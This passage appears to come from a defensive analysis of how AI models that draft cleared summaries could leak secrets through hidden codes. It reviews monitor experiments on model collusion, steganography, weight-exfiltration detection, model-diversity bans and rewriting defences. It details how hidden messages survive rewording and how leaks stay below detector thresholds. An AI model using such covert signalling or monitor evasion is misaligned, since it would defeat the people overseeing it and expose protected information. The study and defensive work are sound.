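The monitor that read only A's messages never reported collusion. In the markets with a code but no stated plans, it could not have done better, because A's script sent the same mix of messages as in the markets with neutral messages. But it also missed the collusion when A openly announced its pricing plans, even though those messages contained evidence it could have used. The monitor that read everyone's messages flagged nearly every honest market, since the other sellers talked openly about minimum prices. It flagged markets least often when the code was the only signal.

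The outsider usually asked for more than B's previous price, so most of its replies counted as "raise" regardless of the message, which could have made the result misleading. When Denamganaï compared each reader with its own usual price instead, the score with the code alone was still 0.635.

This single-author preprint covers one model in one simulated market. Denamganaï supplied the code and scripted the sender, so the experiment shows that the test can detect a partner following instructions, but not that a model would invent a code or use one without being told to.

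The test also can't detect a code based on which facts a message includes, because a faithful rewording keeps those facts. The steganographic gap can reveal this kind of code. In one set of loan summaries, Anwar and colleagues planted a signal in whether the text presented an applicant's education and job favourably. A receiver trained on the signal was right every time, and its accuracy was 28 percentage points higher than that of the overseer's reader.

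### An outsider with the same weights

The outsider in the market had the same weights and role as A's partner, B, and access to the public history. In the first analysis of the markets with a code, rewording A's messages changed B's actions by 0.615 on average and the outsider's by 0.000, so the outsider did not have the convention despite sharing B's weights.

We should expect this from an arbitrary code that appeared only in B's instructions, as we would from a code that an insider gave the drafter. But a drafter that chose its own code might follow habits that its copies share, and the experiment included no such code. Nobody asked the outsider to look for a hidden message either, though a foreign intelligence service could.

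The test would probably miss a convention in the weights. Both the partner and the outsider would respond to the wording, so subtracting one response from the other would leave little or nothing. Denamganaï acknowledges this and proposes repeating the test with another provider's model as the outsider. If the score then grows, shared weights are a likely explanation.

For the port summary, the fresh low-side copy would take the partner's place and another vendor's model would be the outsider. The two models would need to read ordinary text about equally well. In one of the loan tests, the overseer's reader was right only 48 per cent of the time because the summaries were in an unfamiliar style. When Anwar and colleagues had the reader first rewrite each summary in its own style, it reached 65 per cent, and much of the apparent gap disappeared. Using several outside models would make it easier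 to spot when a gap comes from unfamiliar style rather than a hidden code.

### Testing a drafter before deployment

No government agency appears to have described a test of this kind for cleared documents, but an agency could build one fairly easily from these two methods.

A test could begin with several hundred sets of invented reports about a port. The sets would be identical except for the ship named as the one under watch, which would be chosen at random for each set from the same four ships. The drafter would summarise each set under the instructions it will have in actual use, and the usual reviewers would edit and clear the summaries. A fresh copy of the low-side model would then try to name the ship, first without the summary and then with it. Another vendor's model would do the same.

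| Low-side copy | Other vendor's model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Near chance | The copy shares a convention with the drafter, or is simply the better reader |
| Above chance | Above chance | The summaries leak in a way that many readers can use |
| Near chance | Above chance | The summaries leak, but the copy is bad at noticing it |
| Near chance | Near chance | These readers can't find a leak |

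The agency should test the low-side copy with an explicit request to find the ship, to learn whether it can decode the message, and with its everyday instructions, to learn whether it would do so unasked. If the low-side model is an agent that schedules inspections, testers could also reword the summaries and see whether its schedule changes more than that of an agent running on another vendor's model.

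The agency can use the actual low-side service if the secrets are invented. Asking a public model which of four real ships the government is watching would reveal something. To test documents it has already released, the agency would need to run the low-side model inside the classified network, where it could compare the answers with the real files. The model's score without the document would matter more in this test, because the model might have learned about the ship from later news.

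The agency also needs to know that its test works. It could plant a code in some summaries and give that code to one of the readers. If the test misses the planted code, its failure to find others means little. Denamganaï ran such a check, requiring B to follow the code in at least 70 per cent of trial hours. B followed it in 35 of 36.

### What a null result would leave open

Suppose the low-side copy names the right ship for 25 of 100 summaries, the rate expected from guessing. Its true accuracy could still be anywhere from about 17 to 34 per cent. That range includes 32 per cent, the accuracy given by the formula for the port example when each side adopts the obvious mapping 30 per cent of the time. The agency would need about 270 summaries to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a leak that small. If the drafter hid a message in only one summary in a thousand, a test of 300 summaries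 would contain no hidden messages about 74 per cent of the time.

More summaries would not help if the testers asked the wrong question. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, a text can carry a hidden message that none of the tasks reveals. Adding tasks still reduces what a sender can hide. They also prove that a message can look useless until the reader has a fact that the test left out. Similarly, an agent might read a message during the test and act on it only months later.

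The models could also behave differently if they recognised the test. The drafter might notice that the reports were invented and write plainly, or a reader might deliberately give wrong answers. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, adds that AI agents able to authenticate their messages could ignore an overseer who poses as their partner. This is less of a problem with a fresh copy, because it has no password that the agency's own copy lacks.

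Schroeder de Witt also warns that a sender able to leak only one bit could use it to reveal the most damaging yes-or-no fact in the file, such as whether the agency has a source aboard the ship. His paper argues this without experiments, and the leak would work only if the sender and reader settled on the same fact without discussing it. The signalling games give little reason to expect current models in general to manage this. Still, an agency would be sensible to test first for the facts whose release would do the most damage, even if a ship's name is easier to score.

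Any result would apply only to the model versions and instructions tested. If the vendor later updated the low-side model, the agency would have to repeat the test on the new version with the same summaries.

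## Running different models on the two sides

An agency that didn't want to rely on tests could bar the low side from running the model that drafted the text. The ban could cover only identical weights or extend to the whole model family. Under the wider ban, if Gemini drafted summaries on the classified network, no Gemini model of any size or version could run on the unclassified one.

Either ban targets only one of the five requirements for a leak without an accomplice, which is that the reader shares the drafter's convention. The signal may still survive release and reach an AI system that looks for a message and acts on it. A ban also can't stop an accomplice who already has the code, or two agents that learn to read each other's signals over months of exchanging work.

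### What a different reader changes

The main attraction of banning the same model on both sides is that nobody has to find the code first. If the drafter uses an arbitrary convention, a reader that doesn't share it can't decode the message, however well the drafter has hidden it. The signalling games give this some support, since GPT-5.2 misread the light that Gemini 3 Pro used consistently.

The accuracy formula for the port example shows what a ban could achieve. Suppose another vendor's model shares the drafter's focal mapping with probability *r*, and otherwise uses a mapping unrelated to the drafter's. It then names the right ship with probability

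1/*K* + *r* · *p*² · (1 − 1/*K*).

The first term is the score for a blind guess, and the second is the reader's advantage over it. For a fresh copy, *r* is 1, so using a different model multiplies the advantage by *r*. With four ships and *p* = 0.9, a copy is right 86 per cent of the time. Another vendor's model is right 55 per cent of the time if *r* is 0.5, and 25 per cent if *r* is 0.

Nobody appears to have measured *r* for released documents, but several studies have compared different vendors' models in other tasks.

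### Do different vendors' models choose alike?

A ban on using the same model on both sides is meant to leave the receiving model less able to decode the sender's messages. The closest example of this effect comes from game-playing programs that train with copies of themselves. In the two-player version of the card game Hanabi, such programs score about 24 points out of 25 with those copies but do much worse with unfamiliar partners.

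Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, found no such collapse when they mixed two language models. They put one copy of xAI's Grok 3 Mini into teams otherwise made up of OpenAI's o4-mini. Teams of o4-mini alone averaged 11.3 points, teams of Grok alone 14.9, and the mixed teams scored in between. Grok raised the score by about 1.7 points even when it took only one turn in five.

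Grok and o4-mini could play together without sharing private codes, because a Hanabi hint names a colour or a number, which any competent player can use. Both models also scored far below the specialised programs when they played with their own copies, which suggests that they had few private conventions to lose in a mixed team. The mixed teams do show that models from different vendors can work together through the ordinary meaning of signals, which a ban leaves intact. Ramesh and colleagues tested only this pair and call the evidence preliminary.

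Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including a focal-point game. The paper gives no separate score for that game, only a combined rate for six coordination games, which ranged from 62 to 85 per cent across the models. That rate is weak evidence about *r*. One of the six games is matching pennies, in which one player wins by *not* matching. The players also repeated each game for ten or more rounds and could see earlier choices, so a pair that failed to match at first could settle on an option later. Nine of the most capable models never played another model, only fixed strategies such as always choosing the same option.

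Affonso's results on cooperation are more useful because they show how little an agency can learn from a model's brand name. In games that reward selfish play, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time and the later GPT-5 Nano 1.5 per cent. Google's models became more cooperative, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's four largest models all cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time. Two models from the same family can therefore behave very differently or almost identically, but equal cooperation rates would not show that they interpret signals the same way.

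Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring shared focal points. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another, pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

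After Kim and colleagues allowed for accuracy and, on the second leaderboard, for features such as a shared design, models from the same company agreed more by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This could limit what a ban achieves, since the government presumably wants accurate models on both sides.

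Relying on vendors' names is risky because models from different vendors can still make the same mistakes. In the study by Kim and colleagues, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Many models can give the same wrong answer for a good reason, such as a common misconception, but nothing leads them to choose the same arbitrary code. However, Kim and colleagues also cite a study in which language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. Choosing the words of a summary is closer to a creative task than answering questions is.

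### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers faced a similar problem before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently, so that two rarely fail at the same time.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student worked separately to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million randomly generated cases.

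Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If each had failed just as often but independently of the others, that would have happened on about 126.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same cases. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from California failed on all of them too. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures. Four of the 27 programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed this mistake on a poor understanding of numerical analysis rather than the instructions.

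Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Forty years after the experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, which mostly ran models from different vendors. Of the programs these systems wrote, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of those programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, when about 115 were expected.

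Ron and colleagues also compared the programs in pairs. The table covers only pairs in which both programs failed at least once.

| Who wrote the two programs | Pairs | Failed on exactly the same cases | No positive correlation between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent system | 52 | 34 (65%) | 6 (12%) |
| Different agent systems | 158 | 87 (55%) | 50 (32%) |

Changing the agent helped, but more than half of the mixed pairs still failed identically. The percentages are rough because only 21 programs failed, and many of them contained the same mistake. These programs checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by calculating the circle through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

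In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with 12 models and 224 programming problems. They calculated how much a majority vote among three programs would improve reliability if the programs failed independently. The actual improvement was 43 per cent of that, and less than 30 per cent when one model wrote all three programs. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt, so giving one model different instructions on each side would be a poor substitute for a second model.

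All these programmers, human and artificial, were trying to find a right answer, and many of them made mistakes on the same hard geometry. A drafter that picks an arbitrary code has no right answer to find. The programming results therefore apply best to codes that use something every model has learned, such as alphabetical order or an association between two words. For those codes, *r* could be close to 1, in which case a ban would achieve almost nothing. For arbitrary codes, *r* may be low, but a human reviewer is also least likely to notice them.

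### Four hard cases

Suppose a commercial model drafts the port summary, and the government's unclassified platform uses only another vendor's models. Officials who paste the summary into their assistants are then no longer giving it to the model that wrote it. But a foreign intelligence service can buy access to that model, and neither ban applies to the service. To keep the service from using the same model or one trained from the same base, the government would need a model whose vendor sells neither it nor its base to anyone else.

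The narrow ban would allow a government variant of a commercial model, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the checksum. Whether the commercial parent could read the variant's messages probably depends on where the code came from. In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, ordinary Qwen recovered little of its variant's code, while ordinary GPT-4.1 apparently recovered much of its variant's. Neither experiment tested habits that a variant had inherited from its parent, which the two models would be most likely to share. The wide ban would exclude this pair, provided the vendor told the agency which model the variant was built from.

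The narrow ban would also allow an old version of a model on one side and a new version on the other. The update might remove a convention, as seems to have happened between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the light game, or it might leave most habits unchanged. Even the wide ban can fail when the models change over time. Suppose ChatGPT drafts summaries on the high side for two years while the low side uses Gemini, and then the department swaps them. The low side now has a relative of the model that drafted two years of published summaries, even though the two sides never ran the same family on the same day. To prevent this, the agency would have to record which model drafted each page and keep that model's family off the low side for as long as the secrets behind the page mattered.

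GenAI.mil is a more immediate problem, because all three of its suppliers have also agreed to supply the classified networks. Under a wide ban, the department would have to either remove each model family from the unclassified platform or keep it out of classified work. If it kept all three out of classified work, it would have to rely on the other five suppliers there. A cloud company may also supply another developer's model, so a different supplier doesn't guarantee a different model family.

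Offering several models on the low side also gives a message more chances to find a reader. If each of *m* models independently shares the drafter's convention with probability *r*, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *r*)ᵐ.

With three models and *r* = 0.2, that is about 49 per cent. Someone who asked all three would still have to work out which answer to believe.

### The price of a second model

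If one vendor's model is clearly the best at summarising intelligence, a ban forces one side to use a worse one. Kim and colleagues' results suggest the department might have to choose between a strong model that resembles the drafter and a weaker one that doesn't.

The Pentagon already authorises each service separately for classified and unclassified use, so a ban would add less paperwork than it might seem to. But it would make each side's purchases depend on the other's. If the high side switched to a better model, the low side might have to drop a product from the same family and any custom assistants its staff had built on it. Approving a replacement could take many months.

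Safety testing would suffer too. When both sides run the same model, the classified copy probably also makes any dangerous mistake that one of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users discovers, and engineers can correct both copies. With different models, each side has to find its own model's faults, and the classified model has far fewer users. Some tests are cheap to repeat, such as Affonso's 51,906 trials, which cost $1,950 in total. Tests that need classified files and cleared staff would presumably cost much more.

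If the two sides run different models, a flaw or a planted backdoor in one model would be less likely to affect both networks. A second model can also catch some of the first one's mistakes, even if they share others. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that voted.

The wide ban makes the most sense for low-side agents that read every release automatically, because the agency chooses their model and an agent could act on a message without anyone noticing. The agency could keep the drafter's model family out of that one role and let staff choose their own assistants. A ban on government networks would do very little to defend against a foreign intelligence service, and it would be hard to justify giving up the best model for that purpose.

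### How different is different enough?

Vendors' names are a poor measure of difference, as text-unicorn and Palmyra show, and checksums detect only identical weights. Shared mistakes would make a better first check, and an agency could look for them without using any classified text. Nogueira and colleagues compare the number of tests that two programs both fail with the number expected by chance. If the programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, the expected overlap is

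*F*₁*F*₂/*T*.

The same calculation works for models answering questions. Two models that each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong would share about 10 mistakes by chance. If they share 80 and usually choose the same wrong answer, the agency has good reason to reject the pair. A small overlap is weaker evidence for accepting the pair, because two models could make different mistakes and still read a code the same way.

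A more direct measure would be to run the test with invented port reports on two readers, a fresh copy of the drafter and the proposed low-side model. Anwar and colleagues' normalised gap, with the copy as the receiver, then gives the share of the copy's advantage that changing the model removes. This share is 1 − *r* in the formula for the port example.

Besides the gap and the other model's score, the agency should check whether that model's wrong answers follow a pattern. A model that always mistakes each of the two ships for the other scores zero, but anyone who notices can swap its answers and read the message.

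No such test could rule out very rare leaks. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independent failures for software that must almost never fail. To be 95 per cent confident that no more than one page in a million leaks, an agency would need to test about three million pages without finding a leak.

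## Changing the sampling and rewriting what crosses

An agency that keeps one model on both sides could still change how each copy turns its probabilities into words, or have another model rewrite every page before release. Either would probably cost less than replacing the model on one side.

### Temperature, seed and instructions

A "different sampling setup" can mean a different temperature, a different random seed or, more loosely, different instructions.

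A model gives every possible token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the standard formula, in which *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

Raising the temperature makes the tokens' probabilities more even. With two options, going from temperature 1 to 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A model that chooses "harbour" over "port" 90% of the time at temperature 1 (odds of 9 to 1) will choose it 75% of the time at temperature 2 (3 to 1).

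Two copies at temperature 1 both choose "harbour" 81 per cent of the time and both choose "port" 1 per cent of the time, so they match 82 per cent of the time. If one of them runs at temperature 2, they match with probability

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

The table gives some other combinations. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token.

| Drafter's temperature | Reader's temperature | How often they match |
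|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 82% |
| 1 | 2 | 70% |
| 2 | 2 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 2 | 0 | 75% |

If the two options are opposite codes for two ships, these are also the chances that the low-side copy names the right ship. At 70 per cent, it still does much better than guessing.

The model's preferred answer also stays the same at temperature 2, so repeated readings reveal it. If the copy answers 11 times, its more frequent answer is the preferred one about 97 per cent of the time. Using that answer raises the match rate from 70 to 87 per cent. The match rate can't exceed 90 per cent, because the drafter picks the other option one time in ten. A foreign intelligence service that can set the temperature through an API gets 90 per cent from a single reading at temperature 0.

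The agency therefore has to raise the drafter's temperature to affect every reader, and this damages the text. Suppose the drafter gives the correct figure a probability of 99 per cent and a wrong one 1 per cent. At temperature 2, the wrong figure appears about 9 per cent of the time. Pages with 20 such figures would average nearly two errors each, instead of one error every five pages.

Raising the temperature may not obscure the message much, because temperature acts only when the software draws each word. By then, the drafting model's computation may already have determined the signal and given the word that carries it a probability of 99.9 per cent. If there is only one alternative, that word still appears 97 per cent of the time at temperature 2.

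Changing the seed achieves nothing here. The 82 per cent already assumes that the copies draw independently, as they do when their seeds differ.

Changing the model's instructions can do more than raising the sampling temperature, because it changes the context and so may reverse a preference instead of weakening it. But the agency can't easily predict which preferences will change, and it doesn't write the instructions for copies outside government.

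### Recomputing the text on a trusted machine

The seed is more useful as evidence. A hacker or a dishonest contractor could alter the software that draws the drafter's words so that some draws depend on a secret instead of on chance. The page would still read naturally, but if the agency had kept the prompt and the seed, it could work out which words the unaltered software would have drawn.

Rinberg and colleagues designed a check of this kind to catch thieves who smuggle a model's weights out of a data centre inside its answers. It has three steps:

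1. The system logs every prompt and answer, with the seed, the model release and the version of the code.
2. A separate, trusted machine recomputes a random selection of the answers.
3. Security staff investigate tokens that the recorded seed doesn't explain.

The check fails if an attacker can alter the log, take over the trusted machine or predict which answers it will examine. An agency that releases only a few pages a day could examine all of them, so prediction would no longer help the attacker. The log and the trusted machine would have to stay on the high side because the prompts contain the secrets.

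The trusted machine doesn't write the answer again, because one different word would change everything after it. Instead it reads the prompt and the finished answer in a single pass, calculates the probabilities at each position and applies the recorded seed. In a widely used sampling method, the seed gives every token a random bonus, *g*, and the software picks the token with the highest total of score and bonus. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measure how far the token in the answer, *a*, falls short of the token that wins on the trusted machine, *w*:

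δ = (*z*_w + *T g*_w) − (*z*_a + *T g*_a).

If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. If "harbour" has the highest total, 3.10, but the answer contains "port", with 3.08, δ is only 0.02 and rounding could explain it, whereas a δ of 2 would be much harder to explain innocently.

Honest servers produce small gaps because computers round their numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test that put the same prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. But *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by Thinking Machines Lab, shows a graphics chip getting exactly the same result each time it repeats the same multiplication. The main cause of the variation, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes from that post, is that a server's load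 varies, which changes how many requests it processes together.

This variation is too slight to hide much. Karvonen and colleagues found that a provider and a checker using the same seed agreed on more than 98 per cent of tokens. Within 300 tokens, the check could almost perfectly distinguish a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from the original. It also detected a wrong seed and, on Llama 3.1 8B, a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 within a few thousand tokens. The temperature change was harder to detect on a larger Qwen model when the honest servers used two kinds of chip. An agency could use the same check to confirm which version of a model drafted a page.

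### How much can still leak

At each position, the checker accepts only the tokens that honest rounding could have produced. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to choose among them, so a position with *n* acceptable tokens can carry at most log₂ *n* bits. Most positions have only one acceptable token and so carry no hidden data.

Rinberg and colleagues calculate that, for a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, this limits hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of what the traffic could otherwise carry, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200. They give the false-alarm rate as below 10⁻² (1 per cent) in the abstract, but as 10⁻² *per cent* in the main text, which is a hundred times lower.

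This is good protection for a terabyte of weights and poor protection for a ship's name. In a simplified model that Rinberg and colleagues use, about 2 per cent of positions have two acceptable tokens. A page of 700 tokens would then have room for

0.02 × 700 = 14 bits,

and naming one ship in four takes only two.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried to catch slower leaks by combining evidence from many answers. Their monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and, after each answer, multiplies it by

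1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ controls how much each answer changes the score. With *q* = 0.1 and λ = 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and any other answer halves it. If honest answers look suspicious exactly 10 per cent of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. It then has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200, however long the monitor runs.

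The real monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for a suspicious gap, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. Allowing for errors in estimating *q*, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, provided that the prompts, the model and the servers stay as they were during calibration.

When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every simulated attack on four models, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could make their changes look more like rounding. The table shows how the monitor did against the fastest such leak that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested on each model.

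| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Honest answers with a mismatch | Leak, bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 0.030 | 0% |

The attacker could hide messages much better in the output of the two models whose honest output was noisier. At 0.030 bits per token, a hundred tokens are enough to identify one ship out of eight, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say that such rates don't protect small secrets. A simpler alarm did no better, going off on nearly every stream of honest traffic. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine the ratings of individual tokens, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set this alarm to go off at the first token that the earlier method rated dangerous.

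An agency has an advantage over a commercial provider here, because it could run the drafter and the checker on the same hardware with software that always does its arithmetic in the same order. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the checker could then require an exact match. Any mismatch would be a reason to hold the page. A post on OpenAI's community forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that such software produced the same answer every time but took 42 seconds on a task that normally took 26. That delay hardly matters for one summary of a port.

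Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a server had done the calculation correctly without anyone repeating it, but they are far too slow at present. Karvonen and colleagues cite 2,646 seconds per token for a small Llama model, so a 700-token page would take about three weeks.

### When the model itself chooses the signal

Recomputation catches an attacker who interferes with how words are sampled, but not a drafter whose weights make it more likely to write "harbour" whenever the file names a particular ship. The trusted machine has the same weights, prompt and seed, so it has the same bias and the page passes. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their scheme offers no defence when the leak is the model's intended behaviour.

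After a clean result, investigators at least know to look at the model or its instructions instead of the server. The agency could also use the log for a different test. It could replace the ship's name in the logged prompt with another and use the trusted machine to calculate how likely the released page was under each version. If the page was eight times as likely with the real name, its wording favours the real ship over the other by three bits. Pages about equally likely under every name would be reassuring.

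Nobody appears to have tried this on cleared documents, and it would be difficult with a model that reasons before it writes. The reasoning would mention the ship, so testers would have to generate new reasoning many times for each name. A difference also would not show that a low-side copy could read the signal.

### Rewriting by a separate model

Rewording a page can disrupt a hidden message, whether a hacked server or the model itself put it there. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) made an early estimate of how much of a message would survive. They hid random messages in answers to 256 general requests and 254 maths problems, had GPT-3.5-Turbo reword the answers, and tried to recover the messages.

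Of the six methods tested, two adapted watermarks, which are faint statistical patterns that identify a text as machine-written. The other four relied on instructions to a model, which ranged from varying the opening of an answer to devising its own scheme. After the answers were reworded, nearly all the methods carried less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

Suppose an agency releases a thousand reports of 4 kilobytes each. At 3 bits per kilobyte, each report could carry 12 bits, enough to pick out one ship among 4,096. All the reports together could carry 12,000 bits, or 1,500 bytes, which is about a page of plain English or 46 encryption keys of 256 bits. This may overstate the leak, because some of the methods put one message in each answer, however long the answer is. If each report carried only 2 bits, the total would be 2,000 bits.

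An average is also a poor guide to how much any one page leaks. By the formula that Roger and Greenblatt use, a 30-bit message that arrives intact 5 per cent of the time counts as only about 1.2 bits per answer, even though one answer in twenty leaks all 30 bits.

The estimate comes from simple methods and models that are now obsolete, and Roger and Greenblatt warn that more advanced models might find methods people wouldn't think of. Most of the decoders knew the method in advance, as an accomplice would. But when the model devised its own scheme, the decoding model had to work out which scheme it might have used, much as a fresh copy would. This self-devised scheme was one of only two methods that got more than 1 bit per answer through the rewording, though these two also reduced answer quality the most.

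Roger and Greenblatt wanted the rewriter to be weaker than the drafter, so that it couldn't recognise a hidden message and carry it over. A rewriter from the drafter's own family would be a poor choice for the same reason. At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5-Turbo reword GPT-4's answers added only about 5 per cent to the cost. The bigger drawback was lower quality, as an automated judge rated the general answers 8 per cent lower, though the maths answers were hardly affected.

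Later tests confirm that rewording disrupts messages, but they also show how an agency could use it badly. In *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), rewriting every response broke most messages that relied on a choice between synonyms. When a cautious detector selected which responses to rewrite, it rarely selected any. A more active version of the defence rewrote 16 of the 48 responses that contained no message.

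The rewritten responses scored about 0.96 for similarity to the originals, on a scale where 1 means no measurable change. *STEGOGUARD-LM* cautions that such scores don't show that a person would consider the two versions equivalent. Changing "probably" to "possibly" might barely affect the score but lead the shipping agency to leave its ships in port. The reviewer should therefore compare the rewritten page with the original before clearing it.

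Dineen and colleagues tested rewriting on pairs of agents that had already learned to signal to each other. Another agent running the same model reworded the sender's final messages, and the share that the receiver read correctly fell from 98.8 to 45 per cent. Mistakes in the rewriting could account for some of the loss, but among 28 rewrites that the researchers judged to have kept the facts, the receiver read only 12 correctly, compared with all 28 originals.

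In three other games, the rewriter was there from the start. The agents learned more slowly, but by round 60 they had found signals that survived the rewording and were reading 75 to 87.5 per cent of the messages correctly. Rewriting should therefore work better against a fresh copy, which gets no such practice.

### The choice of what to say

Anwar and colleagues told their rewriter to change the wording, sentence structure and formatting but keep every fact, the tone and the degree of uncertainty. An agency would want the same from its own rewriter, but these instructions preserve any signal carried by the choice of facts.

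Suppose the file contains ten harmless facts about the port and the summary has room for five. There are 252 ways to choose five facts from ten, so the choice could carry almost 8 bits. The five facts can also appear in 120 orders, which could carry nearly 7 more. A rewriter can remove the information in the order by always sorting the facts the same way, but it can't remove the information in the selection without dropping or adding facts.

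A real drafter has less freedom than this, because some facts matter more to a shipping agency than others. The remaining choices are still hard to police, since there is usually an innocent reason to mention the channel's depth instead of the number of cranes.

Roger and Greenblatt also tested a rewriter that was given the original question and kept only what was relevant to it. In the port example, it would delete a stray detail about the cranes if the agency had asked about hazards. It couldn't restore a hazard that the drafter had left out, because it wouldn't have the file. Giving it the file would fix that, but the rewriter would then have access to the secret and could hide a message of its own.

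They also note that when a model illustrates a general point with an unusual example, a weaker rewriter may suspect that the choice means something but be unable to find a good replacement. They suggest penalising the drafter for choosing an unusual example when a standard one would do. They leave open how well such standardisation would work on more complex material, such as computer code or scientific papers.

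### Fixed forms and human authors

A fixed form goes further by limiting in advance what the page can cover. Lampson thought that a rigid format could reduce the information leaked through a program's bill to a few bits, and an agency could similarly use fixed forms for routine notices.

A hypothetical port notice with five boxes and four permitted entries for each allows 4⁵ = 1,024 notices, or 10 bits. But most boxes, such as the berth and the day it closes, have one correct entry that the reviewer can check against the file. If only the risk level requires judgement, the drafter has four options, or 2 bits. That is still enough to identify one of four ships, so the agency might also write a rule for choosing the level. It would need to issue the notices on a fixed schedule as well, or the drafter could signal by choosing when to send one.

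A form works only for what its designers expected. A company under attack from hackers needs to know what they did and how to stop them, and no list of prepared entries can cover a new technique. Adding a box for "other information" would bring back free prose. Even a routine form can mislead if the right answer falls between two entries.

For pages that need free prose, an analyst could write the text herself. The model could still search and translate the reports inside the classified network, but none of its wording would appear on the page. She would need to choose the facts from the original reports. If she started from the model's draft, she might change all the wording but keep its selection of facts, as a machine rewriter does, and even a list of highlights from the model could influence what she includes.

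Having people write the reports gives up much of the reason for using a model. If writing a page takes 40 minutes and reviewing a model's draft takes 10, a thousand one-page reports would need an extra 500 hours of work. Warnings would also go out later, and a shipping agency may prefer a warning today that leaks slightly to a safe one next week. No published test appears to have compared fixed forms or human-written pages with machine-written prose for this purpose. An agency might reasonably reserve human authors for files where leaking even one bit, such as whether it has a source aboard the ship, would do serious harm.
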